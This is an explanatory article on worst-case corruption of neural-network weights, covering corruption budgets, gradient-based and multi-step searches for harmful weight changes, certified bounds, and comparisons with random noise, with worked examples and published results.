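# Worst-case corruption of neural-network weights: measuring parameter vulnerability and its links to robustness and generalisation

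## What is weight corruption, and what does its worst case measure?

Parameter corruption, or weight corruption, is a change to a neural network's weights after training. It may be accidental, malicious, or introduced by researchers to test how much damage it would do. Small random changes usually leave the network's accuracy almost unchanged, but a change of the same size in a particularly harmful direction can reduce its accuracy to chance. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring this vulnerability by the largest rise in error that any corruption of a given size can cause.

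### Weights, loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. The weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies its signals as they pass from layer to layer. A small network has thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions. The term "parameter" also covers the constants that a layer adds, but most papers use the two words interchangeably.

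The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. Once the examples are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so we can picture it as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of all the weights. Training moves the weights downhill in many small steps.

The training program finds how to lower the loss by computing the gradient, written g, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. If the entry is 2, raising the weight by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. At a minimum of the loss, the bottom of a valley, every entry is zero.

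The gradient describes the slope of the loss, and the Hessian, written H, describes its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. H is a square table of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th entry of the gradient changes as the j-th weight increases. For any direction, the Hessian gives one number for how fast the loss curves up or down along it, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers rarely write it out and use estimates instead.

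### How weights come to change

Engineers round weights to a lower precision to save memory, and *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) notes that methods for doing this after training are now widely used to serve language models. Weights can also change by accident, when particle strikes, voltage noise or ageing components flip single bits in the memory that stores them. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of error in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*.

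The disturbance is steadier in analogue chips, which store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. Circuit noise, manufacturing variation and slow drift all shift the conductances, and Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, treat the result as random noise on the weights. The remaining source of corruption is tampering. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped bits in a graphics processor's memory, cutting the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%.

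The same notation covers all these causes, although they have little in common physically. The trained weights form a list w, and the changes form a list a, with one entry per weight and zeros where nothing changed. The corrupted network has weights w + a. Sun and colleagues let w stand for any chosen group of weights, such as a single layer, so one part of the network can be corrupted while the rest stays unchanged.

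### The corruption budget

Without a limit on a, the question of the worst corruption has a useless answer, because anyone can ruin a network by overwriting it. The corruption budget supplies the limit. In the definition by Sun and colleagues it has two parts:

‖a‖ₚ = ε and ‖a‖₀ ≤ n

The norm ‖a‖ₚ gives the size of the whole list of changes as one number, and ε (epsilon) is the size the budget requires. The expression ‖a‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of a, so n is the largest number of weights the corruption may change.

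Papers in this literature mostly use two norms to measure the size of a corruption. Suppose a network has three weights and the corruption is a = (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is 0.05. Its L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest single change regardless of sign, which is 0.04. The corruption changes two weights, so a budget with n = 1 would forbid it.

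A budget ε has meaning only for a given norm, so two results with the same ε under different norms are not comparable. In a network with three weights, an L2 budget of 0.05 limits the combined change. A corruption can move one weight by the full 0.05, as in (0.05, 0, 0), or move all three by smaller amounts. An L∞ budget of 0.05 lets every weight move by the full 0.05 at once. In a network with a million weights, moving each by 0.001 satisfies an L∞ budget of 0.001 but puts the corrupted weights at an L2 distance of 1 from the trained ones, a thousand times as far.

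*Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, mostly relaxes the condition to a size of at most ε. This makes little difference in practice, but it guarantees that the worst-case loss change is never negative, because leaving the weights unchanged is now allowed.

### Worst-case and average loss change

Let L(w) be the loss at weights w. A corruption a changes it by L(w + a) − L(w). The worst-case loss change is the largest value of this difference over every corruption that the budget allows:

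worst-case loss change = max over a in the budget of [L(w + a) − L(w)]

Sun and colleagues call this quantity "the indicator". It depends on the weights, the budget and the examples used to compute the loss. Zhang and colleagues later added the average loss change, which replaces the maximum with the mean over corruptions drawn at random from the same budget.

When a chip adds undirected noise, the average predicts the harm better than the worst case, which may be too unlikely to ever occur. But a low average does not protect against a saboteur, who can pick a harmful corruption deliberately. The worst case also limits the harm from every corruption within the budget, whatever its cause. However, nobody can try every corruption, and finding a harmful one proves only that the worst case is at least that bad.

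Other papers study the same two quantities under the name "sharpness", meaning how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. Jacobson and colleagues distinguish "average-direction" sharpness, the rise in loss at a randomly chosen nearby point, from "ascent-direction" sharpness, the rise at a nearby point along the gradient. Still others use the word only for curvature. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) uses it for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the curvature in the most sharply curved direction) or of a rescaled Hessian.

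### What slope and curvature contribute

For small corruptions, a standard approximation, the second-order Taylor expansion, splits the loss change into two parts:

L(w + a) − L(w) ≈ a·g + ½ a·Ha

The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The term a·g is the contribution of slope, which is large when the corruption moves the weights in the direction of the gradient and negative when it moves them downhill. The term ½ a·Ha is the contribution of curvature, which adds to the loss when the loss curves upwards along a.

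Suppose the three-weight network has gradient (2, −1, 5) and a Hessian with 40 in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves equally in all directions. For a = (0.03, −0.04, 0), the slope term is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 and the curvature term is 0.05, so the loss rises by 0.15. Reversing every sign changes the slope term to −0.10 and leaves the curvature term at 0.05, so the loss falls by 0.05. The average change over the pair is 0.05, which equals the curvature term. The slope term also cancels in any average over all directions, because each direction has an opposite. The worst case is a single direction, so its slope term does not cancel. Putting the same L2 budget entirely on the third weight, where the gradient is largest, gives a = (0, 0, 0.05) and raises the loss by 0.30, twice as much as the first corruption.

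Doubling a corruption doubles the slope term and quadruples the curvature term, so the slope term dominates for very small corruptions and the curvature term dominates for larger ones. At an exact minimum the slope is zero, and only the curvature term remains. Sun and colleagues base their estimate of the worst corruption on the slope term. They assume that the gradient is not zero, which is reasonable for networks whose training stopped before reaching a minimum. The approximation holds only near w, so it may predict the actual loss poorly when a corruption is large enough to wreck the network.

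### Why the lowest loss need not be the safest point

Ordinary training minimises the loss at the current weights, regardless of the loss at nearby weights. Sun and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a drawing of a loss curve that has two valleys. Ordinary training tends to end up in valley B, which has a lower floor but steep walls, rather than in valley A, which has gentle sides.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss in the drawing is 0.30 at the bottom of A and 0.20 at the bottom of B, and that the worst corruption within some budget raises it to 0.35 in A and 0.90 in B. The worst-case loss change is then 0.05 for A and 0.70 for B. The network at B has a lower loss when its weights are intact, but it is much more vulnerable to corruption within that budget.

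Real networks differ in this way. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained the same image classifier twice, once computing each gradient from a small batch of examples and once from a tenth of the training data. They then searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss they could find. Both versions classified 99.99% of the training images correctly, but the rise in loss, relative to the starting loss plus one, was about 9% for the small-batch version and about 925% for the large-batch version.

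The drawing is misleading because a curve on paper has only two directions, left and right, while a network has as many independent directions as it has weights. A steep valley is not steep in all of them. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their sharp solutions rose quickly only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole, and stayed fairly flat elsewhere. B is better pictured as a broad plain that rises steeply in a few directions, so a step in a random direction would hardly raise the loss.

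The drawing's geometry does not imply that A will also do better on new data, even though the drawing suggests it. The idea that flat minima generalise well is older than the work on corruption and needs separate evidence.

### Where the measure came from

Sun and four co-authors, at Peking University and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, released their paper in June 2020 and published it in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in May 2021. A network's output depends on both its input and its weights, but they argued that research on vulnerability had concentrated on the input. They expected a study of the weights to help with faulty or noisy hardware, and to show which parts of a network are delicate and how to train sturdier networks. They were less concerned about theft or sabotage because, they point out, an attacker who can edit the stored weights has already broken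 into the system. *GPUHammer* weakens that argument somewhat, because its bit flips exploit a physical side effect of reading memory and do not require permission to write to it.

Keskar and colleagues had already searched for the maximum loss over nearby weights, though they scaled each weight's allowed change partly to that weight's size and wanted to explain generalisation. A more closely related paper is *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), in which Weng, Zhao and colleagues consider sabotage and rounding. They look for an L∞ budget within which they can prove that the network's answer to a given input will not change, rather than fixing a budget and measuring how far the loss can rise. The network may tolerate larger changes than they can prove safe, whereas a search for harmful corruptions may underestimate the possible damage because it can miss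 the worst one.

Worst-case weight corruption is modelled on the adversarial example, an input with a small, deliberately harmful change. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made an image classifier change its answer by altering a photograph too slightly to see. The alteration was equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They attributed the effect to the way a unit in a network computes roughly w·x, the weights times the inputs. If each of many inputs shifts slightly in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the shifts add up, whereas random shifts mostly cancel. Because w and x play the same role in w·x, the same argument applies when the inputs stay fixed and the weights shift.

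Zhang and colleagues call their method the exact counterpart of adversarial training. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst change to the input x, and their method minimises it under the worst change to the weights w. An attacker can tailor an adversarial change to each input, but a corruption is a single change to the weights, chosen for its effect on all the examples together.

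### Three claims to test

Sun and colleagues argue that random trials miss the danger. Their most striking case is ResNet-34, an image classifier with 72.5% accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection. When they moved every weight by 0.001, up or down at random, accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. When they moved every weight by the same amount but took the signs from the gradient, accuracy fell to 22.2%. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contrast in language models, where the loss barely changes in most directions but rises sharply in the worst one. The size of the gap, and whether it persists for larger corruptions, has to be measured.

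They also claim that some layers are much more fragile than others, above all the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Comparing layers fairly is difficult because layers differ in how many weights they have and how large those weights are, so the same corruption budget can be a small change for one layer and a very large one for another.

The boldest claim is that networks trained to resist weight corruption perform better even when their weights are not corrupted. Higher accuracy after such training would not show that the resistance caused it, because the training might improve accuracy in some other way and make the weights more resistant as a by-product.

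## How can the worst-case corruption be found from gradients?

To estimate the worst corruption, Sun and colleagues drop the curvature term from the loss change and find the corruption that maximises the slope term, a·g, within the budget. This simpler problem has an exact solution that takes one gradient to compute. They call this solution a gradient-based corruption.

### The one-step estimate

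Giving each weight's change the same sign as its gradient entry makes every product in a·g positive. The best way to share the budget among the weights depends on the norm.

Under an L2 budget with every weight free to change, the best corruption points along the gradient, so each weight moves in proportion to its gradient entry:

a = ε g / ‖g‖₂, with a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂

Under an L∞ budget the weights do not have to share, so every weight moves by the full amount:

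a = ε sign(g), with a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₁

Here sign(g) replaces each entry of the gradient g with +1, −1 or 0, and the L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sign rule to alter the pixels of a photograph.

If the budget allows only n weights to change, the worst-case corruption changes the n weights whose gradient entries are largest in absolute value. Setting the other entries of g to zero and applying the same formulas gives this corruption.

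Suppose a three-weight network has gradient (2, −3, 6) and the budget is ε = 0.1. The gradient's L2 norm is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7, and its L1 norm is 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.

| Budget, ε = 0.1 | Best corruption | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L2, all weights free | (0.029, −0.043, 0.086) | 0.7 |
| L∞, all weights free | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.1 |
| L2 or L∞, one weight | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.6 |

Limiting the corruption to one weight reduces its effect on the loss only slightly under L2, because the third entry dominates the gradient. The reduction is much larger under L∞, where the other two weights could have moved just as far.

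With every weight free to change, the predicted rise is ε times the size of the gradient g, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the corruption. The dual norm of g is the largest value that a·g can take when a has size 1 in the original norm. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of L∞ is L1. In general, the dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality, a·g ≤ ‖a‖ₚ‖g‖_q, proves that no corruption within the budget can achieve a larger slope term. The general solution moves each weight in proportion to its absolute gradient entry raised to the power 1/(p − 1). This power is 1 for L2 and approaches 0 as p grows towards infinity, where all the changes become equal in size.

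The choice of norm matters more in larger networks. With a million gradient entries of equal size, the predicted rise under L∞ is a thousand times the rise under L2 for the same ε.

Most of the computing time goes into the gradient, which requires a pass over all the examples. Because ImageNet is so large, Sun and colleagues computed the gradient on its validation images. They measured accuracy on the same images, so the steep fall in ResNet-34's accuracy comes from a corruption fitted to the images used to test it. For their other datasets, they computed the gradient on the training data.

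### How far off can one step be?

Because the one-step estimate ignores curvature, it becomes less reliable as the budget grows. Theorem 2 of Sun and colleagues limits the error under three conditions:

- The gradient at w is not zero. Its L2 norm is G.
- The loss is convex within the budget, meaning that it never curves downwards there.
- The loss is smooth within the budget, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Written without brackets, L is this smoothness constant, not the loss L(w). It is at least as large as the sharpest curvature in the region.

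The proof compares a floor with a ceiling. A convex function never drops below its tangent, so the one-step corruption raises the loss by at least the predicted amount, which is εG under L2. For any corruption of that size, the slope term is at most εG and curvature can add at most ½Lε². Dividing the ceiling by the floor gives, for an L2 budget with every weight free,

worst-case loss change ÷ one-step loss change ≤ 1 + Lε/(2G)

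Under an L∞ budget, a corruption of all k weights can reach an L2 length of ε√k, so curvature can add up to ½Lkε². The bound becomes

worst-case loss change ÷ one-step loss change ≤ 1 + Lkε/(2G)

Both ratios approach 1 as ε shrinks, so for a small enough budget the one-step corruption is almost as harmful as the worst one.

The estimate can fail when the loss is strongly curved. Suppose the gradient is still (2, −3, 6), but the loss curves only along the first weight, where the Hessian entry is 400. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the one-step corruption raises the loss by 0.70 through slope and 0.16 through curvature, or 0.86 in total. Changing only the first weight, by the full 0.1, raises the loss by 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2, even though the slope is smallest there. The true maximum is about 2.25, which is 2.6 times the one-step result. The theorem's upper bound on this ratio is 3.9, and it falls to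 1.03 with a budget of 0.001.

### Why the guarantee weakens in large networks and near minima

The number of weights appears directly in the L∞ bound. For a network with ten million weights, and assuming for illustration that L equals G, the theorem limits the worst case to twice the one-step result only if ε is below 0.0000002. The smallest L∞ budget that Sun and colleagues tested was 0.0001, which is 500 times larger.

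Part of this weakness comes from the proof, which replaces the gradient's L1 norm with its smaller L2 norm in the final step. If all the gradient entries have similar sizes, keeping the L1 norm reduces the factor k to √k, so the error term still grows with the network but more slowly.

The L2 bound does not depend on k when every weight can change. But if only n weights can change, the error term becomes Lε√(k/n)/(2G), because the n largest entries may hold only a small part of the gradient. For k = ten million weights and n = 100, the extra factor √(k/n) is about 316.

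Convexity is also hard to guarantee. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, the lower bound in the proof no longer holds, and a one-step corruption may do less damage than predicted. The smoothness constant is rarely known for a trained network. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error grows than for calculating it.

The guarantee fails near a minimum because G approaches zero as training flattens the slope, and both error terms then grow without limit. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) derives what replaces the slope term for adaptive sharpness, which scales the change allowed in each weight to that weight's size. For a very small budget, the worst-case rise in loss depends on the gradient wherever the scaled gradient is not zero. Where it is zero, the rise depends on the largest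 eigenvalue of the scaled Hessian, provided the point is not a local maximum.

Without the scaling, the same argument gives a worst-case rise of ½λε² at a minimum, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H. The most harmful direction is then the one with the sharpest curvature. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so it can't be used to find that direction, and the L2 formula would divide by zero.

The largest possible slope term, εG, equals the largest possible curvature term, ½λε², at a crossover budget of ε = 2G/λ. In the example with G = 7 and λ = 400, the crossover is at ε = 0.035. If further training cut the gradient to a hundredth of its size and left the curvature unchanged, the crossover would fall to 0.00035. For budgets well above the crossover, curvature largely determines which corruption is worst.

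### Taking several steps

Recomputing the gradient along the way lets a search respond to curvature. Zhang and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of constructing adversarial inputs, to build what this literature calls a multi-step corruption:

1. Start with a corruption a of zero.
2. Take a small batch of examples and compute the gradient at the corrupted weights, w + a.
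3. Use the one-step formula to find a small update of size α, and add it to a.
4. If a now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest corruption that satisfies the budget. This is the projection.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole corruption until its length is ε. For an L∞ budget, it sets any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. If only n weights may change, the projection first sets all but the n largest entries to zero. "Nearest" means nearest in straight-line distance for both budgets, because several corruptions could be tied for nearest in L∞ distance.

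Zhang and colleagues usually make one pass through the data, which takes 391 steps for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. The step size times the number of steps must be at least ε, or the search could never reach the edge of the budget. A full pass takes about as much gradient computation as the one-step method, which also processes every example once. The multi-step search moves after computing each batch's gradient, while the one-step method averages the gradients of all batches before moving.

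In the three-weight example, one full step raises the loss by 0.86. Suppose the search instead takes steps of 0.05 within the same L2 budget of 0.1. The first step follows the original gradient, (2, −3, 6). It moves the first weight by 0.014, and the curvature there raises that weight's gradient entry from 2 to 7.7, so the second step moves the first weight much further. The loss has risen by 1.66 after three steps and by 2.09 after five, close to the maximum of 2.25.

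The same process can find the worst direction near a minimum. The gradient at w + a is roughly Ha there, so each update stretches the corruption most along the direction of sharpest upward curvature, and repeated updates and projections turn it towards that direction. At an exact minimum, the full gradient at w is zero, so a search that uses it must start slightly away from w. A search that uses batches can usually start at w, because the gradient for a single batch is rarely zero there.

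The two methods can give very different results on the same network. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-101 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.1. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 82.8% under the one-step corruption and to 55.1% under the multi-step one. The table compares the two methods on networks given only ordinary training. VOC is an object-detection test scored by mean average precision, and BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

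| Task and score | Budget | Intact | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | L2, 0.1 | 94.5 | 82.8 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | L∞, 0.00005 | 94.5 | 81.0 | 62.6 |
| VOC, average precision | L2, 0.2 | 74.9 | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| VOC, average precision | L∞, 0.00005 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| VOC, average precision | L∞, 0.0001 | 74.9 | 52.0 | 43.6 |
| English–Vietnamese, BLEU | L∞, 0.0005 | 30.64 | 30.03 | 6.66 |
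| German–English, BLEU | L2, 0.2 | 35.32 | 34.61 | 32.66 |

A one-step corruption can underestimate how vulnerable a network is. In the English–Vietnamese translator, it barely affected translation quality, but a multi-step corruption of the same size nearly destroyed it.

More steps do not always do more damage. On VOC with an L∞ budget of 0.00005, the multi-step corruption lowered the score less than the one-step corruption. The gradient of a single batch is noisy, and a poorly chosen step size can waste part of the search. Both methods are designed to raise the loss, and a higher loss does not always mean a lower score.

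The best step size varies from model to model. To avoid tuning it each time, Andriushchenko and colleagues used Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed in 2020 to search for adversarial inputs. Auto-PGD records the most harmful point found so far. At set intervals it checks whether the search is still making progress, and if not, it halves the step size and returns to the recorded point. Each update also includes part of the previous one. To apply Auto-PGD to weights, Andriushchenko and colleagues made each weight's update proportional to the weight's magnitude, to match adaptive sharpness, and started from a random corruption within the budget.

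They report that Auto-PGD typically converges in as few as 20 steps. In their check on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using 50, 100 or 200 steps instead of 20 made no visible difference to the measured sharpness. They also used 20 steps for larger image models and the language model BERT, which this check did not cover. Even a search that has converged may have found a corruption that is the worst nearby but not the worst within the whole budget.

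Their measurements also differ from the worst-case loss change because they search for a separate corruption for each batch of 128 or 256 examples and then average the rises in loss. If every search found the true maximum, this average would be at least as large as the average rise that any single corruption could cause across all the batches, because each batch gets its own corruption.

### Lower bounds from searches, upper bounds from proofs

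Any search gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss change, and a better search can only raise that bound. The bound is the loss increase measured at the corrupted weights. The predicted increase, a·g, can't be used instead because it may be too high if the loss curves downwards.

An upper bound requires a proof, called a certificate, that covers every corruption in the budget. The certificates of Weng and colleagues require an extra optimisation procedure. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound that can be calculated directly from the weights and the signals inside the network.

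The bound concerns the margin, the difference between the network's scores for its chosen class and another class. The network changes its answer when any such margin falls below zero. Suppose an L∞ corruption of size ε affects only the final layer, and let z be the list of signals entering that layer. The corruption can lower the chosen class's score by at most ε‖z‖₁ and raise another class's score by the same amount, so the margin can fall by at most 2ε‖z‖₁. If z = (1, 0.5, 2) and ε = 0.1, the margin can fall by at most 0.7. No final-layer corruption of size 0.1 or less can therefore change an answer whose margins are all above 0.7, including those no search has tried.

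For the final layer this bound is exact, since changing every relevant weight by ε in the harmful direction achieves it. For an earlier layer, the disturbance passes through the later layers, so Tsai and colleagues multiply it by the most that each later layer could amplify it. The formula applies to feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in order. It assumes that the functions between layers never give a negative output, never decrease and never magnify a difference between inputs. The widely used ReLU function, which replaces negative signals with zero, meets these conditions.

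The bound may be far from exact for an early layer in a deep network, because the later layers might not all amplify the same disturbance by the maximum amount. Tsai and colleagues extend the analysis to corruption of several or all layers at once.

A limit on how far the margins can fall also limits the rise in cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, because cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores. If no margin between the correct class and another class can fall by more than some amount on an example, the loss on that example cannot rise by more than the same amount. Averaging these limits over the examples gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss change. The true worst case lies between this bound and the largest rise found by any search.

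### The smallest change that alters a prediction

The methods so far estimate the damage from a corruption of a given size. The inverse problem is to find the smallest corruption that causes a given amount of damage. For the loss, the one-step estimate gives a rough answer under L2, where a rise of r takes a corruption of size about r/G. With G = 7, raising the loss by 1 would take a corruption of about 0.14 if curvature did not matter.

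Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, solve the inverse problem exactly for a change to a single layer. Their method starts from a chosen set of output scores, for example one in which a rival class narrowly wins. It then works backwards through the later layers to find what the corrupted layer would have to produce. Let d be the difference between that and what the layer produces now, and let z again be the list of signals entering the layer. The smallest change to the layer's weights that produces this difference has an L2 norm of

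‖d‖₂ / ‖z‖₂

If z = (3, 4), with length 5, and d has length 0.5, the smallest change has size 0.5/5 = 0.1. Strong incoming signals make a layer easier to corrupt in this sense, because the same weight change has a larger effect.

Finding the worst-case corruption of the final layer requires no backpropagation through later layers. The smallest L2 change that overturns the answer lowers the winning score and raises the runner-up's score by half the margin each, and its size is margin/(√2‖z‖₂), where z is the layer's input. Under L∞, the bound of Tsai and colleagues gives a smallest change of margin/(2‖z‖₁). With z = (1, 0.5, 2) and a margin of 0.7, these sizes are about 0.22 and 0.1. Both equal the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient, which is the one-step estimate solved for the size of the change. They are exact because the scores depend linearly on the final layer's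 weights.

The formula also covers many inputs at once, so a user can require some answers to change while the others stay the same. One change to the weights may not be able to meet every target, in which case the formula gives the closest fit. The formula also requires the later layers to be invertible, at least near the current signals. ReLU breaks this condition because it turns every negative signal into zero. Evans and Tanner can still find a suitable change in many ReLU networks, but a smaller one may exist.

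One test of the formula used a five-layer network that sorts points on a plane into four classes, with an invertible variant of ReLU. For one input, the calculated minimum change needed to alter the network's answer was 0.421 in the first layer, 0.198 in the second, 0.151 in the third, 0.104 in the fourth and 0.105 in the fifth. Retraining one layer at a time to alter the answer, with a penalty on the size of the change, succeeded only when the change was larger than the calculated minimum. With a moderate penalty, the attempts on the fourth and fifth layers succeeded with changes of 0.110 and 0.112, within about 7% of the minimum. The heaviest penalty kept the changes below the minimum in every layer, and none of those attempts succeeded.

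The test supports the formula but does not prove that these are the smallest changes that could alter the answer. The theorem gives the smallest change that produces one particular set of scores. A smaller change to an earlier layer might produce a different set of scores that also favours the rival class.

For changes spread over several layers, Evans and Tanner give a lower bound, rather than an exact value, for the size of the smallest L2 corruption that alters the network's answer. The bound is m/(√2·K), where m is the margin and K is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the network's scores can change per unit of change in the weights. In a nonlinear network, K must hold throughout the region of weights being considered, so an estimate made only at the trained weights does not prove the bound.

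A ten-layer linear network was retrained one layer at a time to change its predicted class for a single training point. The resulting weight changes were never smaller than the bound and followed a similar trend from layer to layer. When several layers could change together, starting from the first, the total change needed became smaller as more layers were included. Testing only one layer at a time can therefore overstate how much change a network tolerates.

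Large language models do not meet the conditions for the exact formula, so for one such model, Phi-2, Evans and Tanner replaced the backward calculation with a linear approximation based on the gradients at the current weights. They applied it to low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with one that has fewer independent directions. They estimated that matrices of rank 2,560 could be reduced to about rank 1,900 without changing the model's outputs on the samples they considered. The more conservative Lipschitz bound gave a limit of about rank 2,100. They recommend the approximation for studying sensitivity, but not as a formal certificate, because it is most accurate for changes small enough to leave the pattern of activity inside the network roughly the same.

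## How much worse is the worst case than random noise?

A gradient-based corruption follows the steepest slope of the loss. A random corruption of the same size points almost at right angles to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss when it is small. The gap between their effects widens as the number of weights increases and narrows as the corruption grows.

### Random directions and the gradient

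Suppose a random corruption changes all k weights, with an L2 length of 1 and a uniformly random direction. The squares of its components along any k perpendicular axes add up to 1, and each square averages 1/k because all directions are equally likely. One of these axes can point along the gradient, so the corruption's component along the gradient has a typical size of 1/√k. This component is the cosine of the angle between the corruption and the gradient, or their overlap.

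The typical overlap is 0.58 with three weights, 0.1 with a hundred, and 0.001 with a million. With 23 million weights it is about 0.0002, which is an angle of 89.99 degrees.

Sun and colleagues derived the full distribution. If η is the absolute value of the overlap, its probability density is

p(η) = [2Γ(k/2) / (√π Γ((k − 1)/2))] · (1 − η²)^((k − 3)/2)

The factor in square brackets, where Γ is the gamma function, only makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three weights the exponent is zero, so every overlap from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With 23 million weights the exponent is about 11.5 million, and the density is concentrated in a narrow spike at zero. The chance that a random corruption captures at least 1% of the available slope is then about 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰.

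Trying many random directions hardly helps. The best of 10,000 usually has about four times the overlap of a typical one, which is still less than 0.1% of the maximum.

### Theorem 1: the worst case and the average

For an L2 budget with every weight free to change, Theorem 1 of Sun and colleagues compares the two kinds of loss change when ε is small. Zhang and colleagues later wrote the average out in full:

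worst-case loss change ≈ εG

average loss change ≈ ε² tr(H)/(2k)

G is the L2 length of the gradient, and tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries. tr(H)/k is the average curvature over all directions.

When we average over random corruptions, the slope terms of opposite corruptions cancel, leaving only the curvature term. This term is half the sum, over all pairs of weights i and j, of Hᵢⱼ × (change in weight i) × (change in weight j). When i and j are different weights, the product of their changes is as likely to be negative as positive and averages zero. When they are the same weight, the product is a squared change, which averages ε²/k. Only the diagonal entries of H therefore contribute, and the average rise is ½ tr(H) ε²/k. In the earlier three-weight example, the trace is 120, and the formula gives the same average rise of 0.05.

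For small corruptions, the worst case grows in proportion to ε and the average in proportion to ε², so their ratio, 2kG/(ε tr(H)), doubles when ε is halved. Random noise therefore looks almost infinitely safer when ε is tiny, partly because harmful and helpful corruptions cancel in the average. The change caused by a small random corruption, ignoring its sign, is typically about εG/√k. The worst case is about √k times larger than this for any small ε, or about 4,800 times larger for 23 million weights.

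At an exact minimum, the increase in loss from a small weight change depends only on curvature, and the ratio of the worst-case increase to the average increase equals the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the average curvature. If the loss of a network with a million weights curved upwards equally in 1,000 directions and was flat in all others, the worst case would be 1,000 times the average.

### Ten thousand random corruptions of a language model

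Sun and colleagues checked the theorem on an LSTM language model, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time. They drew 10,000 random corruptions with an L2 length of 0.0005 and recorded how much each one changed the loss. Their theoretical figures imply that the model has about 23 million weights. The table shows the limit that the absolute change in loss stayed below for a given share of the corruptions.

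| Share of random corruptions | Theoretical limit | Measured limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.000015 | 0.000040 |
| 95% | 0.000018 | 0.000048 |
| 99.5% | 0.000025 | 0.000070 |

For the gradient direction, the predicted rise εG is 0.044, more than 600 times the change that 99.5% of the random corruptions stayed below.

The measured effects of random noise are 2.7 to 2.8 times the theoretical ones. Curvature is unlikely to explain this, because it would raise all three limits by roughly the same amount, but the excess grows from 0.000025 at the 90% level to 0.000045 at the 99.5% level. The measurements look more like a bell curve centred on zero and 2.7 times as wide as predicted.

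Several things could widen the curve this way, though the published figures are not enough to tell them apart. The loss may have had a steeper gradient on the examples used for the random trials than on those used to compute G. The corruptions may have affected only about a seventh of the weights. Rounding may also have added scatter, because each weight moved by only about 0.0000001, close to the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic for the larger weights.

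The figure of 0.044 is a prediction, and it fits poorly with another result in the same paper. It implies a gradient with an L2 norm of 88. A gradient's L1 norm is never smaller than its L2 norm, so under an L∞ budget of 0.01 this gradient predicts a rise in loss of at least 0.88. But when Sun and colleagues applied the gradient-based corruption at that budget, the LSTM's log perplexity (its average loss per word) rose by only 0.27. Either the slope flattens quickly away from the trained weights or the two experiments measured the loss on different scales. The factor of 600 is therefore less certain than the finding that random corruptions of this size do almost nothing.

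### The gap in five trained networks

The main comparison measures the scores that users care about under L∞ budgets, where worst-case and random corruption both move every weight by ε and differ only in the signs of the changes. The table covers two image classifiers, a German-to-English translation Transformer, a small feed-forward network that parses sentences, and the LSTM. A dash marks a score within 0.1 of the uncorrupted network's score.

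| Network and score | Intact | Random, 0.001 | Gradient, 0.001 | Random, 0.01 | Gradient, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet accuracy | 72.5 | – | 22.2 | 30.3 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 accuracy | 94.3 | – | 36.1 | 75.1 | 10.0 |
| Transformer, BLEU | 35.33 | – | 33.62 | 34.82 | 0.17 |
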